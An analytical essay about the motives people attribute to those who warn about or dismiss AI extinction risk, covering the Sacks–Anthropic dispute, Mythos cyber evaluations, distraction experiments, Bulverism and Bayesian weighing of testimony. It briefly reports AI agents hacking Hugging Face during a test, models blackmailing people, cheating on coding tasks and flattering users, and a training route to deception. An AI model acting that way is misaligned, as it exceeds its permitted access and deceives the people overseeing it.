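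The insult "doomer" works, according to Sun, because Silicon Valley's factions share a belief that new technology makes people richer and freer. They see a doomer as a passive pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. Some founders win admiration by going to the other extreme, which Sun calls vice signalling. Her examples are Mechanize, a start-up that advertises its aim of automating all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan is "Cheat on everything". Such slogans fit Wernerfelt's model well, because a founder who mainly wants the respect of others who admire boldness can tolerate offending a lot of other people.

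People who do technical work on AI safety are partly protected from the insult. Sun points out that some of the researchers behind the biggest advances in AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, are raising the alarm, which gives the work prestige among technical people. Companies also want such work because it is hard to sell a model that doesn't do what its users want. Journalists and policy specialists have less protection. Sun says that believing in existential risk is rather low status in both fields, and that colleagues in the media make fun of people who do.

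Sun describes a different status ranking inside frontier AI companies in *chinese peptide physiognomy*, a post in her newsletter. She places long-standing LessWrong members near the top, along with former physicists and financial analysts. LessWrong has discussed AI risk for years, so worrying about it may not harm a career at these companies. But Sun attributes the companies' success to raw technical talent, so these people may owe their standing to their skill rather than their opinions.

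If Sun's impressions of these audiences are right, the same sentence is much better evidence of what a speaker believes in some groups than in others. Suppose that among start-up founders, 30% of those who are worried about extinction say they are, and so do 1% of those who aren't. In a group that admires such worries, 90% of the worried say they are, and so do 45% of the others. A listener who starts out 50% confident that the speaker is worried should become about 97% confident after hearing a founder say it, but only 67% confident after hearing it from a member of the admiring group. The reverse holds for the claim that AI is nothing to worry about, because founders can say this with little social risk, while someone who says it in a group of worried people may lose some friends.

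The insult can also have effects without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Sun mainly worries that impressionable young people will choose careers that look bold over ones that look cautious. Few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI or to make it safer, so she thinks what they find embarrassing could affect how much safety work gets done.

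## Motives attributed to people who warn about AI and to people who dismiss the warnings

Calling someone who warns about AI a doomer doesn't explain why she is worried. Some critics also attribute a motive to her, such as money or attention, and some worried people attribute motives to those who dismiss their warnings. Such accusations are sometimes testable, because a person with the motive should behave differently from a person without it.

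### Money, attention and consistency

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thinks that warnings of extinction owe more to science fiction than to science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch for Halloween 2024, he tried to explain why people who understand AI still give such warnings. He argued that companies that train large models can use fear to win rules that burden their competitors, especially those that let anyone download their models, and that entrepreneurs can use it to interest investors. Warnings also bring cheap publicity and let a company or a politician pose as the rescuer. Some people could make money by helping companies comply with new rules. Ng mentions a conflict of interest involving a prominent backer of SB-1047, a safety law proposed in California.

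Ng also says he has seen people become more alarmist, without planning to, after mild remarks about the dangers of AI brought them attention or praise. Once they have taken a public position, they may feel bound to stay consistent with it.

These motives predict different behaviour. Someone who warns to attract investors should stop if the warnings start to put investors off. Someone who wants attention should change the subject when the audience gets bored, whereas someone who feels bound by her earlier statements should carry on. The desire to be consistent can also affect people who have said for years that the danger is imaginary.

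A desire for attention is a weak explanation for why researchers resigned from AI companies over safety, since they gave up well-paid jobs with little idea how much attention they would get. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, compares several resignations. Jacob Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike had said much the same when he left OpenAI in May 2024, but his post had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first 48 hours.

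Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread further partly because the public had by then turned against data centres. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. This can happen with true warnings as well as false ones, and nobody needs an ulterior motive.

Ng warns that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess". He says this is why he usually argues about what a policy would do, and he declares his own strong support for open-source software. His next version of the accusation, in the spring 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, was narrower. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. His main targets are organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. He cites a British study which found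 that warnings of extinction had largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment did better.

Ng therefore looks at whether critics of AI hold a consistent position or promote whatever works at the time. That is a fair way to test whether a campaigner cares about the electricity that data centres use, for example, but it is less useful for testing whether she fears extinction. If she thinks AI will kill everyone and finds that nobody listens when she says so, she has a sincere reason to talk about jobs instead, even though this may mislead people about which danger worries her most.

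### "Doom trolling"

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing in a glossy report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks Anthropic did the equivalent when it published a report on AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, the only moral response is to stop and to try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

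This leaves out the argument that a careful builder is better than a careless one. Newport thinks companies that make this argument are only pretending to be reluctant. But a company that sincerely believed the argument, even mistakenly, would both build AI and warn about it, so doing both isn't evidence of insincerity.

One of Newport's readers objected that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their product was dangerous and kept selling it. Another answered that those companies hid the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. A desire for profit could lead to either behaviour, depending on how customers and investors react. Frightening people would clearly be bad for Ford, but it could help an AI company if investors take the danger as a sign that its technology is powerful. However, one investor, Gavin Baker, criticised Dario Amodei in August 2026 for turning the public against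 AI and worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*

Newport later changed his mind about the motive. In September 2026, after several Anthropic employees had said publicly that AI might kill billions of people, he wrote *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Conversations with people connected to the companies had persuaded him that a sincere commitment to futurist ideas drove much of their irresponsible behaviour. He still thought that nobody knew how to build superintelligence and that making current models larger would not be nearly enough, so his opinion of the danger evidently didn't depend on his first account of why people warned about it.

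The two accounts also lead to different predictions. A cynical company should avoid experiments that could embarrass it, while a company that thinks humanity's fate depends on winning a race should care less about the damage it does along the way. Newport points to the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks OpenAI was desperate to do well on a test it saw as a step towards superintelligence. But he admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score because it was interested in selling shares to the public, so the incident doesn't show which motive mattered more.

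### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI couldn't threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was using fear to obtain strict rules that it could easily follow and smaller competitors couldn't. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's article *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

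If Sacks was right, Anthropic should have wanted rules that applied to small companies too. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the Californian law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and would gain nothing by harming start-ups, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

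The exemption is good evidence against the simplest form of the accusation, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Anthropic over companies just above the limit. Suppose the law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but less than 0.01% for one with $65 billion, the annual rate Anthropic had reportedly reached by August 2026. Anthropic may also have accepted the exemption because the law wouldn't have passed without it. But SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, which would do little to harm a competitor.

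Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about who should make the rules. The White House wanted to ban state AI laws for ten years, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic called this "too blunt". Amodei said he would prefer one national standard but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. A sincere fear of AI could explain that position, but so could wanting a law in place before competitors catch up. Axios adds that Sacks and others on the White House team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology interests, which had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

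Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied that a regulation's effect depends on what it contains, and that Anthropic had tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Sacks objected that a regulatory agency would make companies queue for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. These predictions about the agency could be right whatever Anthropic wants from it. Kahn makes a similar point in favour of regulation. Food safety rules are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow, but the public is better off with them, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

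### Prejudice against artificial minds

In 2023 Robin Hanson suggested that people treat AIs as outsiders partly because they are prejudiced against minds made of metal, and partly because they fear change and know little about what future AIs will be like. He gave a probability of less than 1% to the scenario he thought most people feared, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, acquires very different goals and kills everyone. He thought so many others took it seriously out of prejudice rather than for profit.

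One way to look for this prejudice is to ask the same people about humans as powerful as the AIs. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, note that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to those humans. Someone who accepted only the humans, and could give no reason for the difference, would look prejudiced.

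But most people who fear AI give another reason, which is that they expect its goals to be unlike those of humans. One reader of the essay thought that a single superintelligent human would also be likely to bring disaster, because that person's preferences would probably be selfish. Prejudice could still explain why the fear comes easily to some people. It could equally explain misplaced trust, if someone likes machines so much that she assumes a clever one must be good.

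### Explaining those who aren't worried

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that companies could encourage doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits, as tobacco companies had encouraged doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought most of the doubt up to then was honest. In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy wrote of "AI risk denialism", a harsher term that implies the evidence for the danger is strong.

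AI companies in similar commercial positions have said different things about extinction, so profit doesn't determine what they say. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, doubted speculative predictions and wanted people to concentrate on current problems, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). All four companies had a great deal of money at stake. A critic can say that the first three were advertising their power and that Meta was avoiding regulation, but then the desire for profit doesn't predict which approach a company will take.

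People in the AI safety community have also suggested explanations that have little to do with money. A forum essay illustrates some of them with invented characters. A scientist denies the danger because he has always dealt with anxiety by denying its cause. A young researcher listens to confident senior colleagues and skips her slides about extinction because she is afraid of looking foolish. A podcast host can't picture how an AI would kill anyone, and a programmer associates the subject with overwrought activists. Only the scientist clearly believes what he does because he wants to. The characters show how a person could come to dismiss the danger, but not how many people do so for these reasons. The essay acknowledges that there are also rational arguments for dismissing it.

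A simpler explanation, for which there is some evidence, is that people who dismiss the warnings may not have come across the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least worried about catastrophe. But the survey can't show that learning about AI safety makes people worried, because people who already think the danger is absurd have little reason to read about it, and those who read a lot may also make friends who share the worry.

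In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May, argue that academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI mainly because it threatens their status and income. Their examples are the claims that chatbots are too unreliable for serious work, that using them does great environmental damage, and that companies built them by theft. They say that the motive doesn't refute these arguments, and they spend most of the essay on the arguments themselves. For instance, they calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything an average American does.

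Kumar and colleagues list extinction among the worries that deserve serious attention, and their essay isn't about people who deny that AI could cause it. Their theory could still apply to AI risk, but its prediction is unclear. A writer who resents AI might welcome the idea that it could kill everyone, since that is the worst thing anyone can say about it. She might also reject the idea, because it implies that the machine threatening her job is extremely capable.

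Kumar and colleagues offer one observation that could count as a test. They say that data centres existed for decades, but people only became concerned about their environmental effects once they disliked AI for other reasons. One would expect this if the concern were a rationalisation. However, they also report that AI's environmental toll could double or triple within five years, which would give people a new reason to worry at about the same time.

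### The argument over Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human labour. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they published in November 2025, attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables instead of evidence. The book's online supplement cites cases of AI models blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all these things. They add that developers have made language models much easier to control by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, and that they see no reason why this should suddenly stop working.

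When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found its arguments reasonable but suspected motivated reasoning because its writers stood to make a fortune from AI. Another replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. The second reader argued that if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, they would probably lose their donors and their jobs.

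Commenters then debated whether these salaries were large. Some pointed out that safety researchers at OpenAI could earn as much or more, and that Barnett might become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Others replied that $600,000 was a lot of money by almost any other standard. But how much a person would lose by changing his mind is a better measure of the motive than the size of his salary. Soares used to be an engineer at Microsoft and Google, so he could probably earn more by giving up his warnings and going back to industry. Yudkowsky's earnings elsewhere are harder to estimate. Barnett would probably lose the most if Mechanize does well.

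Barnett replied that he had argued against the case for AI risk in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Yudkowsky replied that he had received a separate gift, intended partly to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. The first time was in 2001, when he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress towards AI, that making AI safe might be a problem.

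These histories suggest that neither man formed his opinion because of money. Money could still make the opinion harder to give up, and it affects who can afford to argue about AI for a living. Donors who fear AI pay people who share that fear, and investors who want more AI pay people who want to build it. An outsider will therefore find well-paid advocates on both sides even if nobody changed an opinion for money.

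One participant complained that hardly anybody had discussed the essay itself. Some readers did discuss it, and one argued that certain dangerous behaviours would only appear in very capable systems, so their absence from present models isn't reassuring. This is a substantive reply to Barnett and colleagues, and the salaries of the people involved don't show whether it is correct.

### Whether the warnings followed the money

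The warnings about AI began long before there was investment to attract, which counts against the claim that people invented the danger to attract investors. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine that could improve its own intelligence might quickly become far more intelligent than humans. Newport, who thinks the idea is nonsense, also traces it to the 1960s. Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on global risks in 2006, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, an influential book about the danger, in 2014.

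Swoboda and colleagues cite a report that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and argue that ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry. They also note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the 2023 statement, and many of them didn't share the executives' financial interests.

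The idea came before the investors' money, so the money didn't create it. But we can't infer from this why a particular company repeats the idea today. An executive could have found an old, sincere argument and realised that it would impress investors.

When Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios reports that people widely took his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing". The two explanations imply opposite things about whether the post would help the company. Axios adds that influential people in AI had been saying similar things for years, which makes it less likely that Hubinger chose his opinion to suit the share sale. He could still have timed the post to suit it, but the obvious reason for the timing is that Coxon had just resigned and Hubinger was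 backing him up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The programme was called Project Glasswing. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", though he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an early reader who said that the announcement "smells overhyped".

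Anthropic's claim about the danger of Mythos could be tested, unlike a claim about extinction. If Anthropic had made up the danger for publicity, outsiders should have found that Mythos was little better than earlier models. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it improved on earlier models, especially in simulated attacks that require many steps.

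In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined all the public evidence it could find. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into a single index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good, and they had honest reasons to think so. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had relied on tests so easy that both models got nearly full marks.

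The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published in 21 organisations' software. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

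Curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, was a harder test. Its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools, and Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though Mythos didn't discover new types of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities weren't just "hype", but that it might have improved at finding flaws mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whom critics had accused of alarmism about Mythos, was "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities.

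Anthropic therefore had a real danger to warn about, though it may have overstated part of it. The tests can't show whether it also wanted the publicity. A true warning can also be advertising, and giving away credits is a common way to win customers. Altman had a commercial motive too, since he was criticising a competitor's product.

By August 2026 his own company, OpenAI, was similarly saying that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks, and Kahn reports that it had introduced stricter controls partly for this reason. OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold, which is harder to dismiss as marketing than the announcement alone. These events don't show that AI could cause extinction, because breaking into computers is a much smaller achievement than permanently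 escaping human control.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think people warn about extinction to distract from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called such talk a diversion tactic by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that technology companies use these warnings to look responsible and so face less pressure over current problems. This motive makes sense only if the people giving the warnings expect them to distract others.

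*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for this distraction. They ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Hoes and Gilardi registered their predictions in advance.

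The experiments randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a comparison group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

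Headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms after reading these headlines, whereas distraction should have lowered those ratings. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings of immediate harms did not reliably change. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

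One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several predictions. The effect didn't reappear when they measured the same thing in the third experiment. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a few headlines about extinction don't make people much less concerned about present harms.

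The experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. They also don't show whether Gebru is right about anyone's motive, because people can try to distract the public and fail. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results also don't show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A legislature has limited time for AI, and could spend it on extinction even if voters were as worried as ever about biased hiring software.

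## When a speaker's motive bears on the truth of the claim

Even if some executives talk about extinction to distract people from present harms, AI could still cause extinction. Rejecting the claim because of their motive would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief true or false by its origin. A council makes the same mistake when it ignores objections to a new bus timetable because they all come from property developers. The developers want to sell houses, but they may also know where people will need buses. People can also commit the fallacy by accepting a warning because the person who gave it was brave.

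Yet most people trust an electrician more than a smoke-alarm salesman, with good reason. A speaker's motive can affect how much a listener should learn from a claim without showing that the claim is false.

### Bulverism

In *God in the Dock*, a collection of his essays, C. S. Lewis complains about a version of the fallacy that he kept meeting in the 1940s. Someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and, without showing it, explains how the opponent became so silly. Lewis called this Bulverism after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that her husband only says so because he is a man, and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone.

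Lewis was writing mainly about followers of Freud and Marx, who traced people's opinions to childhood complexes or class interests. He asked them whether such causes taint all thoughts or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue. If all thoughts are tainted and therefore untrue, so are the theories of Freud and Marx. If the taint doesn't make a thought untrue, it doesn't discredit anyone else's opinions either. So these followers have to say that only some thoughts are tainted, and then they need a way to find out which.

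Showing that someone wants a claim to be true doesn't show that it is false, because some of the things people want to believe are bound to be true. Lewis imagines doing his accounts and concluding that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum, because studying Lewis's psychology can't reveal the balance. His wishes become relevant only if the sum is wrong, when they may help explain the mistake.

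Lewis also noticed that both sides can point to the other's motives. A critic of Christianity can say that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world, and Lewis could answer that modern people have every reason to hope nobody will punish them there. Both remarks may be fair, but neither helps to settle whether Christianity is true. The same applies to "that is marketing" and "that is denial" if the speaker stops there.

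Elsewhere in the collection, Lewis says that only a fool would ignore a doctor's warning about alcohol poisoning because the doctor himself drank too much. This is a useful reply to people who dismiss a laboratory head's warning because he keeps building AI. His conduct may be reckless, and it may give reason to doubt his sincerity, but it has no effect on how dangerous the technology is. His warning is less well supported than the doctor's, though, because nobody has confirmed what superhuman AI would do in the way that plenty of sober doctors have confirmed the effects of alcohol.

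### Debunking arguments

Lewis thought that the origin of a belief sometimes matters. Later in the essay he distinguishes causes from reasons, and says that a belief is worthless if causes alone can explain it. That goes too far, because a thermometer's reading is entirely the result of causes, and it is informative because the temperature is one of them. If the needle has jammed at 20 degrees, the reading still has causes, but it is uninformative because the temperature is no longer one of them.

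Philosophers have turned this idea into what they call a debunking argument:

- A person holds a belief because of some process.
- That process would have led to the belief whether or not it was true.
- Once the person learns this, the process no longer gives them any reason to hold the belief.
- So they should suspend judgement, unless they have some other support for it.

Philosophers disagree about how to word the second step. Some ask whether the process is generally reliable, and others whether it would have given the same answer if the truth had been different. The jammed thermometer can pass the first test but fail the second. In a room that somebody always keeps at 20 degrees, its reading is always correct, but it would still show 20 if the heating failed.

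The argument can show that a belief lacks support, but not that it is false. Suppose a woman's thermometer reads 20 degrees and she finds out that it has jammed. This gives her no reason to think the room is at some other temperature. She should go back to whatever she would have thought without the thermometer, which in a heated house might well be about 20. If a second thermometer also reads 20, she can keep her original belief. Similarly, suspending judgement about AI risk means returning to the estimate that the remaining evidence supports, rather than putting the chance of extinction at zero or 50%.

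Some debunkers want a stronger conclusion. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala discuss attempts to show that religious beliefs are unjustified, or even false, because of how the human mind evolved. They say such arguments at first seem to commit the genetic fallacy, then consider whether the arguments would work better if the process that produced the beliefs tracked falsehood. A thermometer wired backwards would track falsehood in this way, so a reading of "warm" would be evidence of cold.

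A warning about AI would be evidence of safety only if companies warned more often when there was no danger. To do that, they would have to know whether their products were dangerous, and they don't know whether AI will cause extinction. If they did know, a company with a lethal product might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did, while a company with a harmless one could safely boast about how frightening it was.

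A debunker also has to limit which beliefs the argument undermines. Some philosophers use evolution to undermine particular moral beliefs that they reject, while others use it to undermine belief in objective moral truths altogether. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that nobody can consistently do both. If the broader argument works, it also undermines the moral beliefs that the first group wanted to keep. The same problem arises outside ethics, where, as Kahane says, debunking is also a familiar form of argument. If a critic holds that status determines everyone's opinion about AI, this undermines calm opinions as well as worried ones, probably including the critic's own.

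A critic who makes a debunking argument also needs positive evidence that the particular person would have held the belief whether or not it was true. He can't just challenge her to prove that her mind is working properly, because she would have to use her mind to do it, and he would face the same problem if he had to prove that his own was. Such evidence is rarely available for a whole belief. If friends' approval raised a researcher's estimate from 5% to 20%, the debunking argument undermines only the extra 15 percentage points.

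### Testimony and argument

Lewis's bank example is clear because the accounts can be checked. Suppose instead that a man asking for a loan says he has plenty of money in the bank but won't show anyone his accounts. The lender has only his word, so it now matters a good deal that he wants the loan.

In the second case the lender is relying on testimony. So is a listener who adopts Geoffrey Hinton's figure when he says that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seems not unreasonable, and that listener has to consider Hinton's knowledge, honesty and possible motives. Suppose instead that someone argues that developers reward AI models for answers people approve of, that people sometimes approve of convincing falsehoods, and that training will therefore sometimes reward a model for deceiving them. Anyone who can check the two premises can judge this argument without knowing the speaker's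 motives or circumstances.

Most of what people hear about AI risk mixes argument with testimony. A company may base an argument on an experiment that only its own staff have seen, so outsiders have to take that premise on trust. Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking was testimony from an interested party. The company's motives mattered less once the AI Security Institute had tested the model, because people could look at the results. Even a published argument is partly testimony for a reader who can't follow the technical steps, since she depends on someone else to tell her that they are sound.

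The case for a large extinction risk also contains judgements that nobody can check yet, such as how a system much more capable than any human would behave. A speaker's motive can influence those judgements without affecting the rest of the argument. So it makes sense to apply any discount for motive only to the parts of the case that rest on the speaker's word.

### How much a warning is worth

How much a speaker's motive should reduce the weight of a bare warning depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

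Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then hears a warning from a person with nothing to gain. She thinks such a person would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, producing 90 warnings, and unreal in 900, producing 180. A third of those 270 warnings would be correct, so the one she heard should raise her estimate from 10% to 33%.

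The table gives the same calculation for two other speakers and shows what she should think if the speaker has the chance to warn but says nothing.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Is paid to warn | 95% | 80% | 12% | 2.7% |
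| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% | 7.4% |

The paid speaker is the most likely of the three to warn about a real danger, but his warning is weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger. It still raises the estimate slightly, so learning that he is paid can take the listener back towards 10% but gives her no reason to go below it. His silence would be much more informative than his warning. For the speaker who loses by warning, a warning is more informative than silence, because people expect him to keep quiet whatever he thinks.

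The same calculation applies to reassurance. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, and someone whose salary depends on people staying calm says that it is safe. If he would say so in 95% of cases where AI was safe and 80% of cases where it wasn't, the listener's estimate of the danger should fall only to 8.6%. Suppose instead that an employee of an organisation that campaigns against AI risks her job to say that the danger isn't real. If she would do so in 30% of cases where AI was safe and 3% of cases where it wasn't, the estimate should fall from 10% to about 1%.

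Much of the disagreement about laboratory heads is over which row of the table they belong in. People who call the warnings marketing put the laboratory heads in the second row. People who take the warnings seriously often put them in the third, arguing that a company doesn't normally gain by telling the public that its product might kill them. Both descriptions fit some of the facts, since such warnings could attract some investors and have annoyed at least one.

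If a listener starts out thinking the two rows equally likely, the warning should take her to only about 14%, not halfway between 12% and 53%. People who gain by warning do it far more often, so the warning itself should raise her confidence that the speaker gains by it from 50% to about 93%. To get much above 14%, she would need other evidence about his interests, such as what happened to his company's sales or share price after earlier warnings.

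All these percentages are invented, and those in the first row fit a fire inspector better than someone talking about extinction, because even an honest expert can easily be wrong about a danger that has never occurred. Whether speakers are disinterested matters less when they know less about the danger. If disinterested experts would warn 50% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, their warning would raise the estimate from 10% to about 16%, close to the 12% for the paid speaker.

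### Measured effects of money in medicine

Medical researchers can measure how much a financial interest matters because they have thousands of studies to compare. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For results about harm, the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

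On the usual checks of method, the review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or kept track of them afterwards, and the sponsored studies were better at concealing which treatment a patient was getting. Yet their conclusions matched their own results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including by shaping its question, design and analysis, leaving out unfavourable results, and putting a favourable "spin" on the conclusions.

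Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this definitive evidence that industry money biases studies. That is stronger than the review's own grading of the evidence, which was moderate quality for the results and low for the conclusions. Companies may also prefer to fund studies of products that already look promising, which would produce some of the same pattern without bias. A journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues appeared in 2018, but it adds no new data because its searches also ended in 2015.

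Even if bias explains the whole difference, a sponsored study is still worth reading. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent studies favour 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. Independent studies would favour half of all drugs, and sponsored studies would favour 1.27 times as many, or 63.5%. If all the extra favourable results were for drugs that don't work, sponsored studies would favour 47% of those drugs. A favourable result would then raise the chance that a drug works from 50% to 80% if the study was independent, and to 63% if it was sponsored.

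These findings also complicate Lewis's advice to check the sum. Reviewers did, in effect, check the sums, and the sponsored studies passed but still favoured the sponsor. A study can be sound in every step that a reader can see and still mislead because of a question nobody asked or a result nobody published. When somebody with a stake in AI makes a good argument, his motive is therefore a reason to look for what he left out, but not to reject a premise that has passed inspection.

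The figure of 1.27 itself can't be applied to AI risk. Doctors eventually find out which drugs work, and they can compare companies' studies with independent studies of the same kind of product. Nobody has a similar record of past predictions of extinction from AI that shows which came true and which were made by people with a stake in the answer.

### The sign-flip objection

Without such measurements, people usually just name a motive. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers discussed a survey in which superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given lower estimates of the danger than experts had. When someone explained the gap by self-interest, another reader objected that AI developers could equally be said to benefit from playing the danger down, because this protects their profits and makes people admire them for building something wonderful. The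 explanation was too easy to vary, since self-interest could also explain a bias in the opposite direction, and the same argument could be made about nuclear war or climate change.

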